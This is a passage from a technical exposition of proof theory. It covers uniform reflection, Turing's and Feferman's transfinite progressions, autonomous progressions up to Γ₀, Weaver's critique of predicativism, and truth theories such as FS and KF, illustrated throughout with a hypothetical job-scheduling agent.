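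The result gives an agent less than this suggests. Gadsby shows that, for any condition P that a computer can check, PA proves Con(PA) → ∀n P(n) exactly when it proves that it can prove every case of ∀n P(n). If ∀n P(n) is Con(PA) itself, the implication is trivial. (Artemov knows that trivial proofs exist, and counts only those that come from a genuine argument for consistency.) If ∀n P(n) states that an enlarged theory is consistent, the implication is the standard under which the scheduler preferred the false axiom. PA can prove the consistency of PA + ¬Con(PA) case by case, but not that of PA + Con(PA).

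Such proofs are still useful. A scheduler can clear each job as it arrives by finding a proof for that job, without the general sentence. It needs the general sentence if it must establish in advance that no job will ever corrupt the store.

### Reflection as induction

Kreisel and Lévy also found that PA + RFN(PA) has the same theorems as PA with induction up to ε₀ for every formula. One direction of the proof repeats the Goodstein argument. PA proves that, for every ordinal below ε₀, it can prove induction up to that ordinal, and uniform reflection turns this into induction up to ε₀.

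For the other direction, *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) outlines a proof. We unfold a PA-proof into an infinite one, in which "for all x, φ(x)" follows from separate proofs of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. The infinite proof needs no induction axioms, and its height is an ordinal. Next we remove every step that goes through a lemma, which makes the proof much taller but keeps its height below ε₀. The resulting proof contains only parts of its own conclusion, so its lines have limited complexity and we can define truth for them in arithmetic. Induction on the height then shows that every line is true, including the conclusion.

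In 1936, Gentzen used the ordinal ε₀ to prove that PA is consistent. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. According to *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh, 2020), the only principle in Gentzen's argument that is not obviously finitary is that no such sequence exists.

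Goodstein's paper was originally called "A note on Gentzen's theorem". Rathjen reports that the version Goodstein submitted in 1942 claimed that number theory could not prove his result. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the result covered every way of increasing the base, and that Gentzen's system could not express such a statement. Goodstein removed the claim. He could have kept it by considering only bases that increase according to a *primitive recursive* function, one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

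*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports that this restricted result is equivalent, in PA, to the 1-consistency of PA. If the scheduler's queue held all of these sequences, its completion goal would be equivalent to the claim that PA never proves a false Π2 sentence, and so never proves a false completion goal for any queue. Stronger theories have similar limits. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) describes a variant of the sequences that always ends, although ID₂, a theory much stronger than PA, does not prove that it does.

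### Which goal needs which guarantee

The guarantees for the three goals depend on the fact that a theory is n-consistent (consistent with every true Πn sentence) exactly when all its Π(n+1) theorems are true.

Suppose T proves a false Π(n+1) sentence, "for all x, ψ(x)". Then ψ(a) is false for some number a. T proves ψ(a), so T is inconsistent with the true sentence ¬ψ(a). Negation swaps "there is" and "for all", so ¬ψ(a) is a Πn sentence, and T is therefore not n-consistent. Conversely, suppose T is inconsistent with a true Πn sentence. Then T proves its negation, which is false. Putting an unused "for all x" in front of the negation makes it a Π(n+1) sentence, so T proves a false Π(n+1) sentence.

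PA + ¬Con(PA) and job 7's search for a contradiction already give us an example for the completion goal. The settling goal needs an example one level up. Let job 9 go through a list of all the Π1 sentences that PA refutes. Its record shows the current sentence, and the job moves to the next one when it finds a counterexample. PA is sound, so every sentence on the list has a counterexample and the record never stops changing.

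Now consider PA with the false axiom "PA is not 1-consistent". According to this axiom, PA refutes some true Π1 sentence. Job 9 would get stuck on such a sentence, so the theory proves that job 9's record settles. If the other jobs give no trouble, the theory proves the settling goal, which is false. Yet the theory is 1-consistent, so it would never mislead the scheduler about the completion goal. (If it were inconsistent with a true Π1 sentence S, then PA + S would prove that PA is 1-consistent. It would follow in PA + S that PA + S is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.)

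| Goal | Guarantee it needs from T | Axiom stating the guarantee | True sentence that T contradicts if it proves the goal falsely | Theory that falls one guarantee short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store | consistency | Con(T) | Job 12 corrupts the store at step 5000 | any inconsistent theory |
| Completion | 1-consistency | RFN_Π2(T) | Job 7 never finishes | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Settling | 2-consistency | RFN_Π3(T) | Job 9's record changes again after every step | PA + "PA is not 1-consistent" |

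The axioms in the third column get strictly stronger. *Slow Reflection* (Freund 2016) presents Kreisel and Lévy's argument that PA with reflection for Πn formulas never proves reflection for Π(n+1) formulas. The same argument separated consistency from local reflection, with Con(PA) in place of RFN_Πn(PA). A scheduler that adds only the axiom for its completion goal therefore can't derive the axiom for its settling goal. Full uniform reflection includes all of these axioms.

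### Passing soundness on

If T is sound, so is T + RFN(T). To prove this, take any axiom of RFN(T), with its formula φ, and any number a. If T does not prove φ(a), then "if T proves φ(a), then φ(a)" is true because its first half is false. If T does prove φ(a), then φ(a) is true because T is sound. Every new axiom is therefore true of the ordinary numbers, and so is everything deduced from the old and new axioms together. Since the new theory is also sound, the scheduler could repeat the step. RFN(T) adds no vocabulary, so the scheduler's goals remain the same sentences about the same numbers.

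The argument depends on T being sound, which T cannot prove. Philosophers dispute whether anyone who accepts T must also accept that it is sound. If a theory is unsound, adding the claim that it is sound can produce a contradiction. Let U be PA + ¬Con(PA). Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U proves its own inconsistency. U is in fact consistent, so Con(U) is true, but U + Con(U) is contradictory and therefore proves everything. While the scheduler reasoned in U, it was wrong about job 7 but could still trust any proof that the store was safe. Once it adds Con(U), then no matter what the jobs do, it can prove that the store is safe.

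A 1-consistent theory avoids this failure. If T is 1-consistent, Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence, and T remains 1-consistent when we add it. In general, the scheduler can safely add the claim that its theory is n-consistent if the theory is (n+1)-consistent.

The scheduler may also never meet a contradiction that shows its theory is false. Let V be PA + ¬Con(ZF). If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then V is unsound and, by Gödel's theorem, ZF + ¬Con(ZF) is consistent. ZF + ¬Con(ZF) can define truth for arithmetical sentences and proves that every theorem of V is true, so it also proves every axiom of RFN(V). Therefore V + RFN(V) is consistent. A scheduler that started from V could add uniform reflection without meeting a contradiction, and it would still be waiting for a job that searches for a contradiction in ZF.

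## Repeating the step along the ordinals

Since PA + RFN(PA) can't prove its own soundness either, the scheduler can add that claim too. Write T₀ for PA, T₁ for PA + RFN(PA), T₂ for T₁ + RFN(T₁), and so on. Together, the axioms of all these theories form another theory, T_ω, and the scheduler can apply reflection to that as well.

Ordinals number the stages. Every ordinal above 0 is either a *successor*, such as 5 or ω + 1, which comes immediately after another ordinal, or a *limit*, such as ω or ω·2, which has no immediate predecessor. The progression therefore needs three clauses:

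T₀ = PA

T_(α+1) = T_α + RFN(T_α)

T_λ = the union of all T_α with α < λ, when λ is a limit

If PA is sound, then every stage is sound. Otherwise there would be a first unsound stage, because descending sequences of ordinals always end. That stage could not be a successor, because adding reflection to a sound theory gives a sound theory. It could not be a limit either, because the proof of a false theorem uses only finitely many axioms, and some earlier stage already contains them all.

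### Notations for ordinals

To write down RFN(T_α), the scheduler needs the formula "T_α proves y", which requires a program that lists the axioms of T_α. A program for one stage is easy to extend to the next. But at ω, a single program has to list the axioms of infinitely many theories, so the scheduler needs a computable description of how the earlier stages lead up to ω.

Stephen Kleene's system O uses numbers as the descriptions. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, gives its rules:

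- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If d is a notation for α, then 2^d is a notation for α + 1.
- If program number e outputs a notation for every input 0, 1, 2, …, and each builds on the one before, then 3·5^e is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

The notations for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Each finite ordinal has one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs output this sequence.

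All the notations for ω give T_ω the same axioms. But the claim that T_ω is consistent refers to the program that lists those axioms, and PA may be unable to prove that two programs produce the same list. Therefore, from ω + 1 onwards, the theory depends on the notation as well as the ordinal.

### Turing's theorem

Alan Turing introduced such progressions in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). By Gödel's theorem, no mechanical system proves every truth about numbers. Turing hoped that the only kind of step a machine could not take would be recognizing that a given expression stands for an ordinal. He proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it. Adding consistency statements is enough to get this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives the proof in that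 form.

Take the store goal, and let each number stand for a job and a step to check. Let program e do the following on input n:

- If the checks for 0, 1, …, n find no corruption, output the notation for n.
- Otherwise, output 2^(3·5^e).

By a standard theorem of computability, a program can refer to its own number, e. If no job corrupts the store, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 3·5^e is a notation for ω. If some job corrupts it, 3·5^e is not a notation for any ordinal, because that ordinal would have to be larger than its own successor.

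The rules for building theories still assign a theory, U, to 3·5^e in that case, and they assign U + Con(U) to 2^(3·5^e). If a job corrupts the store, U includes everything assigned to the program's outputs, and so includes U + Con(U). U then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if U is consistent, no job corrupts the store". U + Con(U) therefore proves the store goal. If the goal is true, this theory is stage ω + 1 of the progression.

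The infinitely many consistency statements below ω do no work here. In a post to a logic mailing list, Franzen (2003), in *Re: Progressions of theories*, explains that the construction goes to ω + 1 only because a limit is the first place where we can choose an unusual program to list the axioms. If we allow such a choice at the start, one step is enough. We can describe PA's axioms as follows:

> x is an axiom of PA, or x is "0 = 1" and some job corrupts the store.

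If the store is safe, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But the claim that the theory described this way is consistent immediately implies that the store is safe.

Turing had also wanted to measure the "depth" of a theorem by the ordinal needed to prove it. His completeness theorem makes this measure uninformative for Π1 sentences, since ω + 1 is enough for all of them. He had been thinking of large ordinals with simple descriptions, whereas he remarked that a similar completeness proof used ["small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way"].

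### Feferman's theorem

Repeating local reflection does not yield every truth of arithmetic, although Turing conjectured that it would. The argument that limited a single step of local reflection also works at every later stage. Frittaion states that repeating either consistency or local reflection along all the notations in O proves exactly what PA and all true Π1 sentences together prove. This is not enough for the completion goal of the Goodstein queue.

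Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, showed that when the step is uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic has a notation whose theory proves it. His proof is notoriously difficult, but Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025) give a much shorter one in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*. We can follow their proof for the settling goal.

The first step turns the goal into a question about an ordering. Suppose someone tries to show that the record of some job n never settles. They name n, then a step u₀ at which the record differs from its value at step 0, then a step u₁ after step 1 at which it differs from its value at step 1, and so on. A computer can check any finite attempt (n, u₀, …, u_k). An attempt can continue forever only if the job's record never settles, so the settling goal is true exactly when every attempt eventually gets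 stuck.

All the finite attempts can be put in a linear order, L. A longer attempt comes before any attempt it extends. If neither attempt extends the other, the one with the smaller number at the first place they differ comes first. An attempt that continued forever would give an infinite descending sequence in L. ACA₀, a conservative extension of PA that adds sets of numbers, proves that L is *well-founded*, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence, if and only if the settling goal is true.

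The second step returns to arithmetic. ACA₀ + "L is well-founded" has the same arithmetical theorems as PA + induction along L, by the same argument that shows that ACA₀ is conservative over PA. So PA + induction along L proves the settling goal.

In the third step, we repeat reflection along L itself. For each position a in L, let T_a be PA with uniform reflection for every T_b with b before a. We want to show that T_a proves induction up to each such b. Löb's theorem helps here, because it lets us assume, while proving this claim in PA, that PA already proves it. Then T_a can prove:

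for every c before b, T_b proves induction up to c.

T_a also has uniform reflection for T_b, so it proves that induction up to c holds for every c before b. Induction up to b follows. If we add one more position after all of L, the resulting progression proves induction along the whole of L, and hence the settling goal.

With a more carefully chosen ordering, Pakhomov and colleagues find how long the progression has to be:

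| True sentence | Length that suffices along a computable ordering | Length that suffices in Kleene's O |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Π3, such as the settling goal | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π(2n+1), for n ≥ 1 | ωⁿ + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

The lengths differ because a computer can read from a notation in O whether a position is a successor or a limit, which it can't determine for computable orderings in general. Every Π2 sentence is also Π3, so ω + 1 is enough for completion goals too. The bound in the middle column is sharp, since some true Π2 sentence can't be proved along any computable ordering of length at most ω. For arithmetic as a whole, lengths below ω^ω suffice in O, and no smaller bound does. Feferman's original bound was ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

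All of these lengths are far below ε₀, which we needed to prove Goodstein's theorem. So if we may choose any notation, the length of a progression does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove. Pakhomov and colleagues regard the theorem as a negative result for this reason. With natural notations, however, the length does reflect a theory's strength.

### Why the theorems do not give a method

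These constructions do not require the goal to be true. The third step of the argument works for any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear, even one with an infinite descending sequence. The scheduler can therefore write down the theory for its settling goal without knowing whether every record settles. That theory will prove the goal either way, so it is unsound if some record never settles.

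The scheduler can also apply the construction to the negation of its goal, which gives a theory that proves the goal false. One of the two theories is sound, but the scheduler can't tell which without knowing whether the goal is true. Turing's construction has the same defect. If a job does corrupt the store, the theory assigned to his notation is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including that the store is safe.

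Perhaps the scheduler could choose its notations in advance, without looking at any particular goal, by following a *path* through O, which contains one notation for each ordinal that has any, with each notation building on the earlier ones. Feferman proved that uniform reflection along some paths yields every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, a 2021 paper on how theories compare in strength, points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves. The set of arithmetical truths has a definition that begins "there is a set X of numbers such that" and continues with an arithmetical condition on X, but no path that yields all the truths has a definition of this form.

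Other paths miss even Π1 truths. Feferman and Spector (1962), in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories*, showed this for paths definable by a formula that begins "for every set X of numbers" and continues with an arithmetical condition. Kreisel, in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions*, strengthened their result by showing that if the theories along such a path settle every case of a question, a computer could settle every case without them. No computer can decide whether each possible job ever finishes, so some job runs forever although no theory along the path proves that it does.

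### Climbing only along proved orderings

In 1958 Georg Kreisel proposed a rule that blocks these tricks. The agent may repeat reflection along an ordering only after it has proved, in a theory it already accepts, that the ordering is well-founded. A progression that follows this rule is called *autonomous*. Well-foundedness is a claim about all sets of numbers, so the starting theory must be able to express claims about sets. The scheduler would therefore begin with a theory such as ACA₀. If the starting theory is true, every ordering it proves to be well-founded is well-founded, and the next theory is also true.

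The scheduler can no longer use the ordering L to prove its settling goal. ACA₀ proves that L is well-founded only if it proves the goal, so the scheduler would need a proof of the goal before it could start repeating the step along L. The well-foundedness of a natural ordering, by contrast, need not depend on the goal. If the scheduler proves that a long natural ordering is well-founded, it gains a stronger theory in which it can prove that a longer one is well-founded.

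Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently determined in the 1960s how far this can go. The limit is an ordinal called Γ₀. To define it, start with the function φ₀(β) = ω^β. The first ordinal that this function leaves unchanged is ε₀, since ω^ε₀ = ε₀. Let φ₁ list all the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, in increasing order, so that φ₁(0) = ε₀. Let φ₂ list the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and in general let φ_α list those that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Now form the sequence

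γ₀ = 1, γ₁ = φ₁(0) = ε₀, γ₂ = φ_ε₀(0), …, γ_(n+1) = φ_γₙ(0), …

Γ₀ is its limit. An autonomous agent can reach every γₙ, but Feferman proved that no finite series of permitted steps reaches Γ₀ itself.

This leaves some of the scheduler's possible goals out of reach. The theory ID₂ is stronger than the whole autonomous progression, yet even it cannot prove that a certain variant of the Goodstein sequences always ends. If the queue consisted of those sequences, the scheduler would never prove its completion goal by this route.

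### Weaver's objection

Feferman and Schütte tried to find the limits of *predicativism*, the view that we must define each set only in terms of what we already have. The version at issue takes the natural numbers as given. Most logicians accept the ordinal Γ₀ as its limit. Weaver argues in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* that no coherent position would lead someone to accept every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself.

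His argument begins with a rational actor whose limits we claim to know. If we can show that the actor would accept every statement in some set, the actor should be able to see this too, and then go further and assert that the set is consistent. In the case of Γ₀, the step from γₙ to γ_(n+1) is essentially the same for every n, so an actor who understands induction should conclude that all the γₙ are well-founded. It follows immediately that Γ₀ is well-founded too.

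Weaver also compares two forms of Kreisel's rule. Let S_a be the theory for notation a.

- *The rule:* once you have proved that a is a notation for an ordinal, you may accept any theorem of S_a.
- *The axiom:* for every a, if a is a notation for an ordinal, then the theorems of S_a are true.

The autonomous progression uses only the rule. With the axiom, the agent could prove that Γ₀ is well-founded. Why would someone who is willing to apply the rule in every case reject the axiom?

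Kreisel gave several answers. The first was that the general principle relies on the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver objects that each application of the rule relies on the concept just as much. Another answer, as Weaver reconstructs it, is that the proofs for later γₙ use sets that do not yet exist at the earlier stages, so nobody can survey all the proofs at once. But then the agent could not even reach ω, since it would have to see that all the finite levels of sets exist before it had constructed them. Kreisel later suggested that the agent could extract the soundness of S_a from the particular proof that a is well-founded. This would explain why the agent needs a separate proof each time, but he did not work out the details.

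Koskensilta (2006) questioned the general argument about rational actors in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, posted to the same mailing list where Franzén had discussed Turing's proof. Koskensilta believes in measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set, and so believes that set theory with an axiom asserting their existence is consistent. It follows that for each number n, Weaver could accept the claim "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in this theory" by checking it through calculation. But this gives Weaver no reason to believe that the theory is consistent, because Koskensilta's knowledge that Weaver would accept every case depends on a belief that Weaver may not share.

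The example refutes the general argument but not the one about Γ₀, because there the predicativist also has the reason for accepting every case. Koskensilta concedes that the objection about Γ₀ is reasonable. Tait (2006), in the same discussion, argues that every proof in a system can be valid on some conception of mathematics even though the general statement that they are all valid is not. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the predicativist can't make the general statement here.

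Another participant, Xing Taotao, replied that Feferman's predicativist is "an idealized actor whose mind amounts just to the 'autonomous progression'", not a rational actor in Weaver's sense (quoted in Weaver 2006, *Feferman-Schutte*). This accurately describes a program that has the rule but not the axiom, which will stay below Γ₀ however long it runs. But the reply does not show that a rational agent must be like this, and a designer who accepts the rule in every case seems to have no good reason to withhold the axiom.

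Weaver's second, opposite complaint is that, by the predicativist's own standards, the agent may not be entitled to use the rule at all. When the agent proves that a is a notation for an ordinal, it proves induction up to a for *sets*. To conclude that S_a is sound, it needs induction for the property "S_b is sound", but it has not shown that this property defines a set, and the language of S_a cannot even express the property. Tait thinks the difficulty is really about whether the next theory's statements are meaningful, but agrees that Feferman and Schütte's analysis has not resolved it.

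The dispute remains open. Feferman wrote a detailed response to Weaver's paper, but according to Weaver's reply to Tait, the response did not directly address this point, and Feferman seemed to regard autonomous progressions as superseded by his later systems. In *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (2024), Avron complains that logicians have almost totally ignored Weaver's criticism, and develops a predicative set theory that defines Γ₀ and much larger ordinals.

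If Weaver is right, the scheduler need not stop at Γ₀. It could adopt the axiom as well as the rule, but a computer could still list the resulting theory's axioms, so by Gödel's theorem the theory would not prove its own consistency. One of Feferman's later systems gives the agent a word for truth instead of having it choose ordinals. With this word, the agent can express the soundness claims that its old language could not. This system also reaches exactly the ordinals below Γ₀.

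## Adding a word for truth, and Feferman's reflective closure

Global reflection for PA is the single sentence "every theorem of PA is true". Stating it requires a word for truth, which PA's language lacks. The most obvious axioms for such a word are contradictory.

### Why truth has to be a new word

To prove Tarski's theorem, suppose PA's language did have a formula Tr(x) for which PA proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. A computer can calculate s, so arithmetic can express it. The formula ¬Tr(s(x)) has some code, d. Let L be the sentence ¬Tr(s(d)). We made L by putting d into the formula with code d, so s(d) is the code of L itself. PA can carry out this calculation, and so it proves

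L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝)

L is the *liar sentence*, which amounts to "this sentence is not true". By assumption, PA also proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. The two equivalences contradict each other, so PA would be inconsistent.

Making Tr a new symbol does not remove the problem, because L is then a sentence of the new language. The simplest remedy is to require Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A only for sentences A that do not contain Tr. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), this extension of PA is conservative, even with induction for formulas containing Tr. To see why, take any proof that uses these equivalences. It uses them for only finitely many sentences, A₁ to A_k, and we can replace Tr(x) throughout the proof with

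(x = ⌜A₁⌝ ∧ A₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜A_k⌝ ∧ A_k)

PA can prove the equivalences after this replacement, and the induction axioms become PA's own.

The same replacement makes every sentence outside the list untrue, so the theory cannot prove that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. Yet we need the word "true" for general statements like this. As De Coster explains, we can assert "snow is white or snow is not white" without mentioning truth, but we need the word to assert that every sentence of the form "p or not p" is true. The scheduler could now state "every theorem of PA is true", but it could not prove it.

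### Truth from the parts of a sentence

Tarski's own definition of truth works up from the parts of a sentence, and we can turn its clauses into axioms. For all arithmetical sentences A and B, and all arithmetical formulas C(v) that leave only v open:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if and only if A and B are both true.
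- A ∨ B is true if and only if at least one of A and B is true.
- ∀v C(v) is true if and only if C(n) is true for every number n.
- ∃v C(v) is true if and only if C(n) is true for some number n.

These are the *compositional* axioms. For any particular sentence A, we can use them to take A apart and derive Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

Their strength depends on whether the scheduler may also use Tr in induction. If it may not, the theory is conservative over PA. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved this for a very similar theory in 1981, using models. Logicians had no finitary proof until 2015. There is now a fast algorithm that turns any proof of an arithmetical sentence in this theory into a proof in PA, so the new word shortens proofs only a little. If we add the axiom that all of PA's induction axioms are true, the theory is still conservative, but some proofs become super-exponentially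 shorter.

The compositional axioms are conservative but not model-conservative. A nonstandard model of PA contains codes for "sentences" with a nonstandard number of symbols, and Tr has to classify these too. By a result of Lachlan's, no classification satisfies the axioms in some models. In others one does, but it can make "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" true when the number of parts is nonstandard, even though every part is false. Ruling this out by induction on the number of parts requires induction for a formula containing Tr. This problem is less serious than the one with c, the step at which every Goodstein job was supposed to have finished, because Tr has exactly one meaning that satisfies the axioms over the ordinary numbers, whereas no ordinary number could be c.

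Now suppose the scheduler may use Tr in induction. For any formula C, if C(0) is true, and C(n+1) is true whenever C(n) is, then induction on "C(n) is true" shows that C(n) is true for every n. So all of PA's induction axioms are true, and its other axioms are easy to check. The rules of logic preserve truth, so induction on the length of proofs shows that every theorem of PA is true. Consistency and uniform reflection follow, and so does the completion goal for the Goodstein queue.

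From there, the scheduler can use Gentzen's method to prove induction for statements about truth up to each ordinal below ε₀. With this induction, it can prove that every stage T_α of the progression, for α below ε₀ in the natural notation, is sound. The theory has the same arithmetical theorems as ACA, which is ACA₀ with induction for all formulas about sets. To translate ACA into the theory, we replace each set with a formula, and "n is in the set" with "the formula is true of n".

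These new theorems were awkward for philosophers who held that truth is merely a linguistic device. According to De Coster, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland objected that such a device should not yield new results about numbers. But the compositional axioms yield no such results until induction also applies to formulas containing the new word, so the axioms are not solely responsible for the new theorems.

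### How much induction it takes

A formula is *bounded* if each of its quantifiers ranges only over numbers below some limit. Given the compositional axioms, induction for bounded formulas containing Tr is equivalent to global reflection for PA. Kotlarski published proofs of both directions in 1986, but around 2012 Riki Heck and Albert Visser found a gap in one of them. Mateusz Łełyk gave a correct proof in 2023.

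This theory has the same arithmetical theorems as T_ω, the union of all the finite stages of the progression. One sentence produces infinitely many stages because the scheduler can use it repeatedly. If every theorem of PA is true, then so is every axiom of uniform reflection for PA. Bounded induction shows that logical consequences of true sentences are true. Every theorem of T₁ is therefore true, and the same argument applies to T₂, T₃ and so on. To prove the general statement that every finite stage is sound, the scheduler would need induction for "every theorem of Tₙ is true", which is not a bounded formula.

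Some equivalent axioms look harmless. One is that if any finite number of sentences are joined with "or" and the result is true, then at least one of those sentences is true. Adding this to the compositional axioms implies Con(PA). Adding only the converse, that the result is true if one of the sentences is, yields no new arithmetical theorems.

Enayat (2026), in *Tarskian truth theories over set theory*, shows that we can add more induction for truth to ZF than to PA without proving anything new in the original language. As with PA, adding "every theorem is true" to the compositional axioms gives the finite stages of reflection (he proves this for ZF with the axiom of choice). But ZF also has *separation* axioms, which collect the members of a given set that satisfy a formula. If we allow Tr in these axioms, then whenever a statement about truth fails for some number, there is a set of counterexamples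 with a least member. This gives us full induction on the numbers, and with it a proof that whatever follows from truths is true, yet the theory still proves nothing new about sets.

Over PA, by contrast, the claim that whatever follows from truths is true already implies Con(PA). If C(0) and "C(x) implies C(x+1) for every x" are true, then each C(n) follows from them in n steps of logic, so it is true too. This makes all of PA's induction axioms true. ZF also has axioms whose truth we cannot derive this way, and we need their truth to conclude that ZF is sound.

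Adding only the statement that all the axioms of ZF are true is also conservative. But if we make both additions, we can prove that every theorem of ZF is true, and hence that ZF is consistent. An agent that compared each addition separately with ZF would accept both, although the combination is not conservative. It has to test the second addition together with the first.

### Letting the word apply to itself

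The compositional axioms cover only arithmetical sentences. To state that the enlarged theory is sound, the scheduler would need a second truth word for sentences containing the first, then a third, and soon it would again need ordinals to number them. A single word for all sentences would avoid this, but two natural axioms for it conflict:

- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

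The liar sentence L is the negation of "L is true". By the first axiom, L is true exactly when "L is true" is not true. By the second, that happens exactly when L is not true.

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a theory, now called FS, that keeps the first axiom, extends all the compositional axioms to sentences containing Tr, and replaces the second axiom above with two rules. The rules allow us to infer that A is true once FS proves A, and to infer A once FS proves that A is true. FS is consistent, and all its arithmetical theorems are correct. But work by Vann McGee implies that FS is *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that for some formula C, it proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and also proves that C(n) fails for some n.

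To see how, write M₀ for a sentence M, M₁ for "M₀ is true", M₂ for "M₁ is true", and so on. The method that produced the liar also produces a sentence M equivalent to "for some n, Mₙ is not true". FS can prove M by contradiction:

1. Suppose ¬M. Then every Mₙ is true.
2. In particular, each M_(n+1) is true, and M_(n+1) is the sentence "Mₙ is true".
3. By the axiom for ∀, the sentence "for every n, Mₙ is true" is therefore true. It is equivalent to ¬M, so ¬M is true.
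4. By the axiom for ¬, M is not true. But M is M₀, which is true by step 1.

Because FS proves M, it can also prove that M₀ is true, then that M₁ is true, and so on for every Mₙ. But M is the claim that some Mₙ is not true.

A scheduler that used FS would never draw a false conclusion about its jobs. However, no meaning for Tr makes all of FS's theorems hold over the ordinary numbers. Adding uniform reflection to FS also leads to a contradiction, because it combines the separate results about M₀, M₁ and so on into "every Mₙ is true".

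### The Kripke–Feferman axioms

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth keeps the second axiom instead. We build up the set of true sentences in stages, beginning with the correct equations. Once A is in the set, we add "A is true", and once ¬A is in the set, we add "A is not true". We continue through the ordinals until a stage adds nothing new. The liar sentence L, which is "L is not true", never enters the set, because it could be added only after ¬L, and ¬L could be added only after L.

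Feferman turned this construction into axioms. If we call A *false* when ¬A is true, they are:

| Sentence | True exactly when | False exactly when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an equation | its sides have the same value | its sides have different values |
| "A is true" | A is true | A is false |
| ¬A | A is false | A is true |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true | A is false or B is false |
| A ∨ B | A is true or B is true | A and B are both false |
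| ∀v C(v) | C(n) is true for every n | C(n) is false for some n |
| ∃v C(v) | C(n) is true for some n | C(n) is false for every n |

These axioms, together with PA and induction for all formulas containing Tr, form the theory KF (Kripke–Feferman). KF has no axiom stating that every sentence is either true or false, or that none is both, but it can prove both claims for arithmetical sentences by induction on the number of logical signs. It therefore also proves that each of the scheduler's goals is true exactly when it holds.

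By the table, the liar sentence L is true exactly when "L is true" is false, which is exactly when L is false. So L is either both true and false or neither. Many versions of KF add an axiom that no sentence is both, and these versions prove that L is not true. Since this is what L states, they also prove L. A scheduler using one of these versions would assert L and also assert that L is not true.

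### Building the closure

Feferman (1991), in *Reflecting on incompleteness*, wanted a finite procedure for generating the theories whose acceptability is implicit when we accept a starting theory. His *reflective closure* has an ordinary version, which for PA is KF, and a stronger, schematic version.

Feferman measured KF's strength by the *levels* of truth it can recover. Sentences of level 0 are arithmetical, and sentences of each higher level may also mention truth for all lower levels. KF can describe these levels with its single word for truth, and prove by induction that every sentence at a given level is true or false, but not both. Since Gentzen's method gives KF induction up to each ordinal below ε₀ for statements about truth, it can recover all the levels below ε₀.

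These levels correspond to *ramified analysis*, in which a set's definition may refer only to sets of lower levels. Feferman proved that KF has the same strength as ramified analysis below ε₀. As in the compositional theory, the additional strength comes from induction for formulas containing Tr. Cantini (2023), in *Reflecting and unfolding*, reports that without it KF has the same strength as PA.

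For the schematic closure, we first rewrite PA with a new letter P, which stands for an unspecified property of numbers. Induction is now a single axiom:

P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x′)) → ∀x P(x)

Next we add the Kripke–Feferman axioms, with one more stating that the sentence "P(n)" is true exactly when P(n) holds. Finally, we add the *substitution rule*. If the theory proves a statement φ(P) that contains only arithmetic and P, it may replace P with any formula ψ, including one that contains Tr:

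from φ(P), infer φ(ψ)

The closure can use this rule repeatedly to prove induction up to larger ordinals. Suppose it has proved induction for P up to some ordinal α. Replacing P(x) with a formula about truth at level x gives it the levels of truth up to α, and with these it can prove induction for P up to φ_α(0), in the notation used to define Γ₀. This result is again about P alone, so the closure can apply the rule to it. Starting from ε₀, it reaches φ_ε₀(0) and then each later γₙ. Feferman proved that the whole closure is as strong as ramified analysis below Γ₀, the limit of the autonomous progressions.

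Since the axioms do not mention ordinals, a misleading notation such as Turing's cannot enter through them.

Weaver argues that the closure treats P in two incompatible ways. Suppose we replace P(x) with x ≠ x in the axiom "'P(n)' is true exactly when P(n) holds". This changes the right-hand side but not the code for the sentence "P(n)" on the left, so the result may be incorrect. The substitution rule forbids this step because the axiom contains Tr. But the rule does allow substitution in consequences of the axiom that no longer contain Tr. Feferman called this difficulty "the weakest point of the case for reflective closure having fundamental significance".

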